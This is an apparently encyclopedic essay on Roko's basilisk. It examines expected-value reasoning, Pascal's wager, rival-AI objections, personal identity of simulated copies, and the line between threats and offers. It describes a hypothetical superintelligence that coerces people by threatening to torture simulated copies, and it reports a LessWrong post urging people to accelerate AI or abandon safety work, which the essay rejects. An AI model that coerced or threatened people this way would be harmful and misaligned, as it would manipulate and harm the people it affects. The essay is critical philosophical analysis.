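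One LessWrong user argues at length from this sort of weakness that the basilisk may work on humans after all. The user notes that people on the forum agree that the threat fails but disagree about why, and finds none of their reasons conclusive. The user adds that many people are still deeply disturbed by the idea and that some of them seem likely to act on it. The basilisk argument is so simple, the user says, that anyone who considers it will reason in much the same way, so nobody can be confident that they aren't in the group that gives in. The user also answers Yudkowsky's point that people don't know enough about the AI. According to the user, they only need to understand the small piece of its reasoning that decides whether it will torture people, and a human can follow that.

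The reply to Yudkowsky is the most interesting part, but it doesn't go far enough. A person can follow the reasoning "if I punish, they will help". So can the AI, which can then notice that they have already helped and punish nobody. The user concedes that if the AI can consistently discard the reasoning, people were wrong to think it sound. The user also admits that "no" might confirm itself just as well as "yes", because if everybody expects an AI that doesn't punish, nobody gives in and the AI has no reason to punish them. The user leans towards "yes" because of the number of frightened people. But their fear doesn't depend on what the AI will do, so it adds nothing to *d* and gives the AI no reason to punish anyone.

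The claim that everyone reasons alike can also support refusing. If one person's choice is good evidence of what thousands of similar people will choose, then her refusal is evidence that they will refuse too, and if they all refuse, the AI gains nothing from the threat. If people don't reason alike, the AI can infer little about her from the people who give in, and an AI that can reconstruct her mind can see that she was not one of them.

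Weakness of will is also less of a problem here than in ordinary blackmail. Mechanical blackmail is hardest to resist after the letter arrives, when the victim has 24 hours left and paying would stop the program. The basilisk can never create such a moment, because once the AI exists, it is too late to give in. A frightened person only has to resist her own worry in the years before, and she can do that without a binding vow by giving what she would have given anyway.

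The user reaches the opposite conclusion, that a rational person who has already thought hard about the basilisk would try to speed up AI, or at least stop trying to make it safe. This is bad advice even for someone who accepts most of the argument. The user concedes that reacting to the threat might strengthen the logic behind it. If evidence that people give in could lead a superintelligence to torture them, everyone who followed the advice would provide that evidence and make it more likely that somebody builds an AI that nobody can control.

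## Is this AI likely enough to act on?

A frightened reader can accept every objection so far and still feel uneasy. She may think it very unlikely that a superintelligence would punish her, but she can't put the chance at exactly zero, and the punishment would be enormous. Someone who compares acts by their expected value multiplies the two. Let *r* be the probability that helping would save her from the punishment, *T* how bad the punishment is, and *s* what she gives up by helping. She should help if:

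*r* × *T* > *s*

If the punishment is a billion times as bad as the sacrifice, she should help whenever *r* is above one in a billion.

LessWrong's readers were unusually open to calculations like this. Yudkowsky had urged them to "shut up and multiply", and had concluded that it is better to torture one person for 50 years than to let a large enough number of people get a speck of dust in the eye. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a commenter on Roko's post thought even 10⁻⁹ was too high a probability for his AI. The reply, apparently from Roko, was that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save 10⁴⁸ lives on average, and a billionth of that is still 10³⁹.

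### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in a similar way for believing in God. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the four outcomes. If God exists, a Christian gets eternal bliss and an unbeliever burns forever. If he doesn't, the Christian has wasted many hours on prayers and services, and the unbeliever has had Sunday mornings free. The Conversation presents the basilisk as a variation on this wager, and Singler, who studies the episode as a form of implicit religion, puts the comparison in the title of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*

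Pascal's prize is infinite, so any chance above zero justifies the sacrifice, but the basilisk's punishment is finite. Suppose someone gives away all their spare money for 50 years to avoid a billion years of punishment, and each year of punishment is 1,000 times as bad as a year of giving. The punishment is then 20 billion times as bad as the sacrifice, so helping is worthwhile only if *r* is above one in 20 billion. That threshold is very low, but the argument still fails if *r* is below it.

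The basilisk also demands more than Pascal did, since Roko's AI wants all of a donor's disposable income. Roko promised her no heaven in return, only that the AI would leave her alone, and RationalWiki's editors doubt that life under an AI that tortures people would be much of a reward. Freethought Blogs points out that Pascal addressed his wager to everybody, while the basilisk threatens only people who accept about five very specific ideas.

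The most important difference from Pascal's wager is that believing in God does not make God more likely to exist, whereas helping the AI is supposed to make it more likely to exist. Suppose the AI has a one in 1,000 chance of existing without a particular donor's help, and would punish 99,000 other people. By helping, the donor escapes her own one in 1,000 risk of punishment but increases the risk to the others. If she cares about each of them as much as herself, helping does more harm than good once it adds more than about one in 99 million to the AI's chance of existing. This calculation applies to later versions of the basilisk, in which the AI isn't benevolent. Roko's AI would also save lives, but that would be a reason to help it even without a threat.

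Her help may well add less than that. The science fiction writer Charles Stross, whom RationalWiki cites, expects such an AI to develop from a simpler "seed" program that keeps improving itself, so people alive now would contribute to its creation only very indirectly. He compared punishing one of them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for not foreseeing what would become of her family. If a donor makes so little difference, the AI also has little to gain from threatening her.

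### Other gods and other AIs

The usual answer to Pascal, known as the "many gods" objection, is that he considered only one god. Many religions promise bliss to their own believers and punishment to everyone else, so a person who picks one risks punishment from another's god. There might even be a god who punishes people for pretending to believe in the hope of a reward.

This objection works just as well against the basilisk. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a supercomputer called AM blames humanity for its miserable existence, kills everyone except five people and torments the survivors. In Roth's short story *Roko's Wager* (2022), the AI takes revenge on the people who helped create it, because they brought it into a world of boredom and pain. Someone who expected an AI like these would try to stop AI development. It's also easy to imagine an AI that rewards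 people for having refused to give in to threats. Yudkowsky raised the objection in the discussion of Roko's post in July 2010, noting that one could just as reasonably postulate an opposing AI.

Suppose that AI A would torture people who didn't help to create it, that AI B would torture people who did help A, and that at most one of them will exist. A person's losses are then:

| | AI A exists | AI B exists | Neither exists |
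|---|---|---|---|
| She helps A | *s* | *s* + *T* | *s* |
| She refuses | *T* | 0 | 0 |

If *x* is the probability of A and *y* the probability of B, she loses *s* + *y* × *T* on average by helping and *x* × *T* by refusing. Helping is better only if:

(*x* − *y*) × *T* > *s*

Now let the sacrifice cost her 1 unit and the punishment a billion units:

| Chance of A | Chance of B | Average loss if she helps | Average loss if she refuses | Better choice |
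|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | Help |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1,001 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| 1.1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1,001 | 1,100 | Help |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 in a million | 1,101 | 1,000 | Refuse |

Roko's argument covers only the top row. Once B is possible, a difference of one in ten million is enough to reverse the answer, and nobody can estimate the chances of imaginary AIs that precisely. A worse punishment doesn't help the argument, because it raises the stakes on both sides. If the punishment were a million times worse again, the answer would depend on a difference of one in a quadrillion.

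The objection doesn't prove that *x* and *y* are equal. According to the formula, someone whose best guess was that A is very slightly more likely than B would still have to help. But she would be giving up all her spare income because of a difference that she couldn't measure and that her next idea about future AIs could reverse.

Some defenders of Pascal say that people may ignore gods they find bizarre or unappealing. *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends*, a peer-reviewed article, argues that earlier writers never justified this properly, and that some people are blameless or even praiseworthy for considering only one religion. A Jewish, a Christian and a Muslim Pascal would then each have a separate wager. This argument would give the basilisk little support. Even if a person is blameless for ignoring AI B, that doesn't make B less likely, and someone who grew up with Ellison's story could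 use the same defence to consider only AM.

### Would an AI favour its makers?

The two AIs might not be equally likely, though. People have a reason to hurry to build A, which punishes only those who didn't help, and a reason not to build B, which torments its makers. If people can foresee what an AI will do, they should build more AIs like A than like B.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the LessWrong post that advises giving in, makes another argument against symmetry by contrasting the basilisk with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and threatens some arbitrarily huge harm. In the mugging, equally huge benefits seem just as likely, so the possibilities cancel out. The post argues that the basilisk is less far-fetched because it would come from the same planet as its targets, perhaps within a few decades, and they would have helped to cause it.

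This is a good reason to take future AI more seriously than a stranger's story. But AI B would also come from the same planet, in the same few decades, and people would have helped to cause it.

The argument about makers is better, but it works only if people's behavior depends on what the AI will really do. The strength of that dependence is *d*, which also determined whether punishment was worthwhile for the AI. If *d* is close to zero, A gains almost nothing by punishing people who didn't help, and B loses almost nothing by punishing people who did. The basilisk is far better known than its rivals, but that only affects how many people fear it.

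B could still favour its own makers. Suppose two groups are building rival AIs, and each AI would punish anyone who had helped the other group. Both AIs favour their makers, as the argument requires, but a donor to either group is still in danger from the other's AI. A LessWrong user called Interstice argued that so many possible AIs would be competing for influence that nobody could make an informed decision to obey one of them. The others would also have a reason to punish anyone who gave in.

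The post replies that superintelligences able to make acausal deals should be good at cooperating, and would gain more by agreeing than by competing. They might, for instance, agree to demand help for AI in general. But they could just as well agree to leave people alone, and then they wouldn't have to spend resources on punishing anybody.

The punisher might face a wager of its own. The post considers the possibility that a friendly superintelligence from another planet would take revenge on an AI that had tortured people. If the AI expected torture to lose it even a millionth of the territory it could otherwise control, torture would have to make it at least a millionth more likely to exist to be worthwhile. The post's author thinks this is plausible but doesn't know. RationalWiki's editors add that the AI couldn't rule out being in a simulation itself, run by something more powerful to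 see whether it would torture people.

Some asymmetry probably remains, since people are more likely to build an AI that is loyal to them than one that hates them. But loyalty to its makers wouldn't require it to torture everybody else, and people who can build a loyal AI can presumably also build one that doesn't torture anyone.

### A chain of conditions

Another way to attack the expected value argument is to show that *r* is tiny. RationalWiki lists twelve conditions that the basilisk needs, starting with a human brain being able to model a superintelligence in a meaningful way. LessWrong's own article on the basilisk adds that the AI and its target would need a great deal of shared information and trust, which they don't seem to have. If the twelve conditions are independent, the chance that they all hold is the product of their separate probabilities:

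| Probability of each condition | Probability of all twelve |
|---|---|
| 90% | 28% |
| 50% | About 1 in 4,100 |
| 10% | 1 in a trillion |

A scenario that needs many conditions to hold is very improbable, even if each condition seems as likely as not. Vivid details can hide this because they make a story more believable even as they make it less likely. But a large number of conditions isn't enough to refute the wager. If the chance is 1 in 4,100 and the punishment is a billion times as bad as the sacrifice, refusing is on average about 244,000 times as bad as helping. Only the bottom row, which uses 10% for each condition, gives a probability low enough to reject the wager, and somebody could choose 10% just to get that answer.

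The total also depends on how someone divides the story into conditions. Six of RationalWiki's conditions concern simulated copies, which Roko's original argument doesn't need. Without them, the 50% row becomes 1 in 64. The conditions also aren't independent. An AI that could reconstruct dead donors accurately enough to punish them could perhaps also reconstruct the people who had died waiting for it. It would then have less reason to want to exist sooner, and so less reason to punish anyone.

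People often make up such probabilities to suit the conversation. The physicist Enrico Fermi once put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at ten percent, and his colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent was not small if the result might kill them. A LessWrong post, *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, suggests that if Fermi had foreseen the objection, he would have said one percent, or whatever figure let him avoid it.

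*Best career models for doing research?* has an example from LessWrong. Someone asked how likely events on Earth in the next 100 years were to decide the fate of 80 billion galaxies. One answer was about 10%, another 50%. When someone asked how the 10% was worked out, it turned out to be an estimate of something else, the chance that people would finish a friendly AI project in that time.

In 2012, Nick Szabo made a more general complaint about what he called "Pascal's scams". A lottery has known odds, but when people give a low probability to an enormous gain or disaster, it is almost always because their evidence is poor. Multiplying that probability by a huge payoff gives a result that looks exact but is no more reliable than the original guess.

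### Roko's own odds

Roko estimated the risk that he had harmed himself at 1 in 500 in the same thread about research careers. On 9 December 2010, he wrote that he regretted finding "the tools to inflict such large amounts of potential self-harm", even if one multiplied the harm by a small probability. He added in brackets that the probability wasn't very small: "More like 1/500 type numbers here".

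He didn't say that 1 in 500 was the chance of the AI existing, explain how he arrived at the number, or use it to argue that anyone should donate. The number couldn't apply to every AI that someone can describe in similar detail, because at most 500 mutually exclusive possibilities can each have a 1 in 500 chance. But he was clearly still worried, and wrote elsewhere in the thread that those who held the censored knowledge were right to think that releasing it would do more harm than good.

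According to RationalWiki, Roko compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager in a 2020 tweet and argued that the many-gods objection defeats it too. This objection is a better reason to dismiss the basilisk than a lower estimate of the risk. Even a 1 in 500 chance of punishment for refusing to help is no reason to give in if the chance of punishment for helping might be just as high.

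## How could harm to a simulated copy move the person who was copied?

If a person dies before the AI is built, the AI can hurt only a simulated copy of her. Suppose she expects it to demand $1,000 or a year of her work, and to torture a copy of her if she refuses. She has no reason to comply unless she cares what happens to the copy.

The person who was copied may believe that the copy would be her, so its pain would be her own. She may think of it as somebody else and still not want it to suffer. Or she may wonder whether she is already the copy.

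### Would the copy be the same person?

According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong's users thought of a mind as a pattern of information, which a computer could run as well as a brain could. Yudkowsky also held that a second instance of someone is the same person rather than a twin, and that she should care about it exactly as she cares about herself. The article traces this view to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list where futurists discussed a world in which people could duplicate minds.

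*Algorithmic Idealism III* (2025) defines an agent's identity by the consistency of its decision-making, regardless of its body or location. Under this definition, two copies of the same decision process have the same identity.

Other philosophers think a person's survival depends on her body. On what Derek Parfit called the Physical Criterion, a person continues to exist only if enough of her brain does. On biological views, a person is a living human animal, which dies and does not become a computer program. On either view, if the person who was copied has died, she remains dead and the AI tortures a new person.

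Believing that minds are physical doesn't settle the matter, because a physicalist can also accept the Psychological Criterion, as Parfit points out in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*. On this criterion, a person continues if her memories, intentions and character do, provided their continuation has the right kind of cause.

Parfit imagines a machine that scans his body on Earth, destroys it, and builds an exact replica on Mars out of new matter. Some people see this as a way of travelling and others as a way of dying. He then imagines a newer scanner that leaves him alive but damages his heart, so that he has only a few days left. He talks by video to his replica, who has forty years to live and promises to look after his family and finish his book. When Parfit pinches himself, the replica feels nothing. In this "Branch-Line Case", it seems clear that the replica is someone else.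 The basilisk's target is in a similar position, except that her copy meets the terrible end while she lives an ordinary life.

Parfit's view of survival might seem to strengthen the basilisk's threat. He argued that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is the psychological connections between a person now and a person later, and a replica has all of them. An accurate copy made after a person's death would also have them, so if she should care about her own pain next year, it seems she should also care about the copy's.

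But Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, also used the comparison with a replica to argue that he had less reason than he had supposed to dread his own future pain. He wrote that if he knew a replica of him would be in pain after his death, he would not anticipate that pain with fear, and he thought his relation to himself tomorrow was no closer than his relation to the replica. When he managed to convince himself of this, his fear for himself went away for a while. Accepting that the two pains are on the same level can therefore make someone less afraid for herself, instead of more afraid for her copy. The threat works best on a person who accepts that the copy matters as much as she does but still dreads torture as much as she ordinarily would.

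Parfit also imagined that he had committed a serious crime before the scan, and that a judge gave the replica, called Backup, a life sentence for it. Backup protests that he didn't choose to resemble Parfit and didn't exist at the time of the crime. Most people would side with him. Parfit thought that if identity consists only of physical and psychological connections, people may have to conclude that nobody ever deserves punishment. On either view, a copy of an ungenerous donor would not deserve its torture. The threat doesn't depend on the copy deserving it, since it only has to frighten the donor, and Roko himself called the punishment unjust.

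*The Tale Parfit Tells* (Read, 2015) challenges both the method of arguing from such stories and the moral of the Branch-Line Case. It uses Christopher Priest's novel *The Prestige* and the film of it, in which a magician duplicates himself for a stage trick. An experiment could not settle the dispute, because an accurate copy would sincerely say that it was the original, whichever view was correct.

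RationalWiki suggests treating the pattern view as an arbitrary choice, and warns that accepting it gives anyone who can copy you considerable power over you. It adds that the basilisk becomes meaningless for people who reject this view, because they would not feel the copy's torture. That last claim goes too far, since people often care about pain they will never feel.

### Caring about the copy as someone else

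The threat can work even on a donor who holds the bodily view and regards the copy as a stranger. She might pay $1,000 to spare the copy, just as people pay ransoms for relatives without believing that they and the hostage are the same person. She only has to think that simulated beings can suffer and that their suffering matters.

The victim then no longer has to resemble her. *Roko's basilisk* quotes an example by Mitchell Porter, in which a hostile AI called Egbert will torture puppies unless a man in New York buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. The threat can move the man without his believing that he is one of the victims. An AI could threaten invented people just as well, without copying anyone.

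The main doubt is whether the simulated copies would feel anything. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) consider the possibility that consciousness takes a lot of computing power to simulate and has little practical use. Most simulations might then contain only figures that behave like people but experience nothing. They also allow that consciousness may be a side effect of computation, in which case a detailed copy would be conscious whether or not the AI intended it.

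Someone who is unsure can discount the threat without ignoring it. Let *q* be the probability that a copy can suffer, *w* the weight she gives to its suffering compared with her own, *N* the number of copies, and *T* how bad the torture would be for her. The threat then counts for:

*q* × *w* × *N* × *T*

If *q* is 10%, *w* is 1% and there are 1,000 copies, this equals *T*. The threat is then as bad for her as a threat to torture her in person, even though she thinks the copies probably feel nothing and cares about each one a hundredth as much as herself. The AI can make the threat worse by adding copies.

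Compassion is also a reason not to help the basilisk. Unlike a kidnapper, who already has a hostage, the basilisk has no copies to harm until somebody builds it, and it demands help with building it. A donor who cares about simulated beings in general therefore has a reason to keep her $1,000, or to spend it on preventing such an AI.

### Could she already be the copy?

Stuart Armstrong's thought experiment of February 2010 introduced LessWrong's readers to the idea that the target of a threat might be one of the copies. Philosophers had been discussing a similar case since 2004. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines a villain who is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon. The villain receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate has the same experiences and is reading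 the same message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him.

Dr. Evil cares nothing for duplicates. Elga argues that he should surrender anyway, because he can't tell which of the two he is and ought to think each equally likely. More generally, if *N* copies share someone's present experience, her chance of being the original is:

1/(*N* + 1)

With 999 copies, the chance of being the original is 0.1%. If the AI tortures every copy that refuses to pay $1,000, refusing carries a 99.9% risk of torture. Even a completely selfish person would then have a strong reason to pay.

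The AI could run the copies long after the donor's death, but Elga applies the same rule to uncertainty about the time. In his example, a man locked in the boot of a car knows that he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, when he won't remember waking at one. Each time he wakes, he should think it equally likely to be one or two o'clock. Similarly, the donor might be unsure whether she was living in 2010 or in a much later simulation of it.

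### Is one in a thousand the right number?

Elga tried to prove his rule with a story in which experimenters duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, then toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. If it lands heads, only Al wakes, and if it lands tails, only the duplicate does. Elga says that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still think heads 10% likely. From this he derives that, in a case where both wake, each should give himself an even chance of being Al.

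Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that the proof is circular. Suppose Al would be 90% confident of being Al if both of them woke. When he learns that only one has, his confidence in heads should be:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

This is all consistent. A person's confidence in heads stays at 10% only if they began with even chances, and those even chances are what Elga wanted to prove. Azhar and colleagues still think even chances are reasonable when there is no reason to favour either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) likewise concludes that the rule rests on plausible assumptions, because the laws of probability don't imply it.

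In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) describes a case in which Dr. Evil makes 999 copies of a student called Dakota and puts the thousand Dakotas in coloured cells. The colours run from green to red and back, changing so gradually from cell to cell that nobody can tell neighbouring cells apart. By Elga's rule, Dakota should think she is as likely to be in any cell as in the next one, and therefore equally likely to be in any of the thousand. But she can see that her walls are green. Weatherson thinks Elga could avoid this problem by defining "indistinguishable" more strictly.

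Weatherson's more serious complaint is that the rule confuses risk with uncertainty. A coin has a known chance of landing heads, but a person who can't tell whether she is a copy may have no basis for assigning an exact probability. He also notes that, on some theories of knowledge, the original has evidence that her copies lack. She knows that she has hands, while a disembodied copy only seems to know this. She could then dismiss the threat, but her copies would wrongly dismiss it with the same confidence.

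It isn't even clear how to count copies. Turchin and colleagues observe that somebody could in theory split a computer running one mind into two computers running the same mind, each using half the energy. This shouldn't double anyone's chance of being in a computer. They suggest weighting each mind by the energy its computation uses. If a simulation uses a millionth of the energy a brain does, 999 copies together weigh about a thousandth as much as the original, and the person's chance of being a copy falls from 99.9% to about 0.1%. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) also denies that the number of copies alone determines such probabilities.

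### Why believe that there are any copies?

Elga stipulates that the Philosophy Defense Force never sends false or misleading messages. An AI trying to get $1,000 has a reason to lie, since it can claim to have made 999 copies without making any.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes pure uncertainty about which person one is, as in Dr. Evil's case, from uncertainty about what the world is like. The fraction 1/(*N* + 1) covers only the first, so the donor must also ask how likely it is that the copies exist. If *t* is the probability that the AI is telling the truth, her chance of being a copy is:

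*t* × *N*/(*N* + 1)

This assumes that claiming more copies doesn't make the AI any more believable.

| Copies the AI claims to have | If she is certain it is truthful | If *t* is 1% | If *t* is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5 in a million |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.999% | 0.999 in a million |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | Almost 1% | Almost 1 in a million |

Her chance of being a copy can never be higher than *t*, however many copies the AI claims. A compassionate person feels more pressure with every extra victim, but a selfish person who wonders whether she is a copy feels hardly any more after the first few. The basilisk hasn't sent a message, so the donor's only evidence for the copies is an argument that people have made about the basilisk.

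The person threatened could also make copies. Elga admits that Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with brains in vats that share his experiences, each of which will be tortured if it surrenders. If the Force has 999 duplicates and Dr. Evil has 9,999 brains, the chance that he is one of the brains is 9,999/10,999, or about 91%, and he should not surrender. The Force could respond by making more duplicates, and he could respond by making more brains. Elga was uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race". This escalation resembles the problem of rival AIs that punish people for opposite choices.

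Even a donor who was sure she was a copy might gain nothing by paying. Her $1,000 would be part of the simulation, and nothing she did in a simulated 2010 could help create the AI that was already running it. Paying would save her only if the AI checked what each copy did and followed its policy of punishing only those who didn't pay. By then it would have no further use for the copies, and might torture all of them, spare all of them or switch them off.

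### What would a copy care about?

Newcomb's problem raises the same uncertainty in a simpler form. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could predict choices almost perfectly only by simulating the chooser's thoughts in detail. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. The chooser therefore can't tell whether she is the real person in front of the boxes or the simulation the predictor is running to decide whether to fill box B.

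If she is real, taking box B alone costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, taking it alone makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in the real box. With an even chance of each, the average gain from taking one box is:

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

Neal concludes that even a causal decision theorist should take one box. But the chooser's simulated copy will never spend the million, and the predictor will presumably switch the copy off soon after it decides. If the copy would care only about itself, the chooser should decide as though she were real, and under causal decision theory she should again take both boxes.

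Neal finds such indifference bizarre and doubts that it is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared nothing for anyone who merely resembled her would have no reason to care about her own future self. Neal uses this to argue for more concern for others. Parfit held a similar view, but found that it made him less concerned about himself.

With a threat, caring can have the opposite effect. Suppose an AI runs a copy of a living woman to find out whether she would pay $1,000, and tortures the copy if it refuses. A copy that cares only about itself should pay, but one that cares only about the original should refuse, because the AI will then learn that threatening her is useless. If the original is already dead, nothing the copy does can affect her.

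| What the copy cares about | Newcomb's problem, under causal decision theory | The AI is testing a living person | The AI is punishing copies of a dead person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only itself | Take both boxes | Pay | Pay |
| Only the original | Take one box | Refuse | Either choice |

The entries for paying assume that the AI would spare copies that pay. The threat therefore depends on the copies being selfish, whereas Neal's case for taking one box depends on the copies wanting to help the original.

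Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and predicts whatever most of them choose. The real and simulated choosers then do best by deciding at random, each with a probability of about 99.98% of taking one box. On average this earns the real person eight cents more than $1,000,000, because there is a chance that the real person takes both boxes while most of the simulations take one. Neal takes this to refute the idea that the real chooser and the simulations are all one person who must make the same choice.

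### Could an AI rebuild a dead person from records?

Neal's predictor examines a living person, measuring her brain and body in great detail, perhaps including the strength of individual synapses (the connections between brain cells). It also has to know exactly what is in the room where she will decide and isolate that room from the outside world, because a stray memory or a broken pencil could change her mind. Even then, quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. Neal thinks the predictor could probably, in principle, make a conscious being quite similar to her, but that for some people the copy would have a significant chance of choosing differently.

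An AI built decades after the donor's death could not measure her brain. It would have only her emails, photographs and medical records, and what other people had written about her. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the data needed to rebuild her would no longer exist, and the AI could not recover it without reversing entropy, roughly the tendency of physical traces to become scrambled. Some LessWrong users were worried enough to look for ways to erase evidence of themselves so that no AI could rebuild them.

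A rough calculation suggests that a person's writing contains too little information for an AI to reconstruct her mind. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. A person who writes 10 million words in her life leaves about 60 million characters, or 480 million bits of data, which is about one bit for every 200,000 synapses. Many synapses may not matter to who she is, and recordings or a sample of her DNA would add information. But an enormous number of minds could have written the same words, and the AI would have no way to tell which was hers.

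Turchin and colleagues take the prospect more seriously. They include "resurrectional" simulations, made to bring back the dead, among the kinds that people are most likely to be living in. An AI might try to make up for the missing data by running a great many minds that fit the records. One of them could match the donor by luck, and the rest would be strangers who believed they were her. Even people who accept the Psychological Criterion disagree about whether the matching mind would be her. Parfit explains that some versions of the criterion allow any cause for the continuity, while others require a reliable one, which would rule out a lucky guess.

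If the person who was copied is compassionate, a rough likeness would be enough to move her, because she only needs to believe that it can suffer. It would move her much less if she fears that the copy will be her. Parfit thought that psychological connections come in degrees, so a partial likeness might deserve partial concern. But a mind built from her emails would have what she told people and little of what she kept to herself.

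The worry that one is already a copy requires the closest match between copy and original, because Elga's rule covers only people whose experiences are indistinguishable. A woman reading about the basilisk may have a slight headache and leave no record of it. A copy without the headache doesn't count towards *N*. She could still wonder whether she was in some other kind of simulation, but Elga thinks it reasonable to give such ordinary sceptical possibilities very little credence.

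RationalWiki offers worried readers the related argument that if the AI's simulation of you is too poor to predict your refusal, it is also too poor to be you. This isn't quite right, because Neal's very similar copy might still choose differently when the decision was close. The argument is more convincing for someone who has firmly decided to refuse, since a good copy of her would very probably refuse too.

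Death prevents the donor's mind from being copied only if nobody scanned her brain first. If she had agreed to a scan in order to become an upload, she would leave a far better record than someone who was never scanned, and whoever held it could threaten her copy without guessing what she was like.

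## How do threats against simulated minds compare with offers of uploading?

An AI that wants a person's help could threaten to punish a simulated copy of her, or it could offer to upload her, giving her centuries of pleasant life in a computer after her body has died. In both cases, what happens to a simulated mind depends on whether she helps. Yudkowsky's advice was to refuse threats and accept trades that benefit both sides, so someone who follows it has to know which kind of proposal she is facing.

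Philosophers and political scientists have studied the difference between threats and offers since the 1960s, mostly with robbers, employers and governments in mind. The main works don't discuss uploads, so applying them to an AI extends them beyond the cases they cover.

### What makes a proposal a threat?

Nozick's essay "Coercion", published in 1969, the same year as his paper on Newcomb's problem, is the starting point for most later work on threats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person making a threat says they will bring about a consequence if, and only if, the target does a certain thing. An ordinary offer has the same form. A robber who says "your money or your life" is making a threat, but a drug company with an expensive cure could propose the same exchange as an offer.

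A proposal is a threat if the outcome the target likes less is worse than her baseline, meaning what would normally happen to her, and an offer if it is no worse. A robber makes a threat because people who keep their money don't normally get hurt. A travel agent makes an offer because people don't normally get free holidays. By this test, the basilisk makes a threat, because people who ignore AI don't normally get tortured. An AI that promises to upload its helpers makes an offer, provided that everyone would otherwise die in the usual way.

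Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. In his example of where these differ, a slave owner who beats his slave every day says one morning that he will skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should be beating the slave. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the target prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

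In another of his cases, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant favor as well. The addict prefers what usually happens, which is getting the drug for $20, so the dealer is making a threat.

The philosopher Michael Gorr wanted the target's preferences to settle every case, including those where the two baselines agree. But then anyone who wanted a free upload could call a price of $1 a threat. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion is the usual starting point for recent work, held that a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the target worse off than she ought to be. This often means that the threatener would violate her rights. Wertheimer's view is more plausible, but hard to apply here because nobody has settled whether people have a right to be uploaded.

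### An AI that uploads everyone else

Suppose an AI announces that it will upload only the people who helped create it. Everyone else will live out their lives and die, but the AI won't torture anyone.

Let an ordinary life and death be worth 0 to a person and a life continued as an upload be worth 100. If we leave aside what it costs her to help, she gets 100 by helping and 0 by refusing. Whether the AI is threatening her depends on what she could otherwise have expected:

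| What the AI would do without the demand | What that is worth to her | Change if she refuses | Change if she helps | What the AI is making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload nobody | 0 | 0 | +100 | An offer |
| Upload everybody | 100 | −100 | 0 | A threat |
| Upload half of all people at random | 50 | −50 | +50 | Both |

Philosophers call the mixture in the bottom row a "throffer". The encyclopedia counts throffers as threats because refusing one leaves the target worse off than usual.

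The same announcement could also be a threat to one person and an offer to another. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), the political scientist Baldwin defines the baseline by what the target expects when the attempt to influence her begins, so a $100 bonus isn't a reward to someone who was expecting $200. By his definition, this AI makes an offer to someone who had never heard of uploading, but a threat to someone who had looked forward to it for 20 years.

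Roko's AI was supposed to be benevolent, and a benevolent AI that could give everybody a longer life would presumably do so unless it had some reason not to. Leaving people out to influence them would therefore be a threat, though it sounds much milder than torture. An AI with no interest in human welfare would otherwise upload nobody, so the same proposal from it would be an offer.

### Closing the other exits

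Some offers look coercive even though refusing them leaves a person no worse off. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) imagines that a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and offers him a terrible job there. The man can take the job or starve. Then the owner of the island's only other factory, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks that both owners exploit the man but that only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper stopped him from looking for better work on the mainland.

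He applies the same rule to medicine. A dealer who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges a sick man an outrageous price is coercing him. If the dealer has the only penicillin left because an accident destroyed the rest, charging that price is exploitation but not coercion.

If an AI were the only agent that knew how to upload people, demanding years of work in return would be exploitation on Zimmerman's account. If it had sabotaged every other laboratory working on the problem, the offer would be coercive. Joel Feinberg counted more offers as coercive than Zimmerman did. In his example, which Kiener retells in *Coercion*, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. Feinberg thought this was coercive, even though the millionaire did not make the child ill, because the mother has no acceptable alternative. On this view, an AI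 that demanded years of work for an upload might be coercing a dying woman who had no other hope, even if it had done nothing to cause her illness.

The encyclopedia suggests that some of this argument is about words. The kidnapping is what coerces the man on the beach, whatever one calls the job offer that follows.

### Which baseline does a refuser need?

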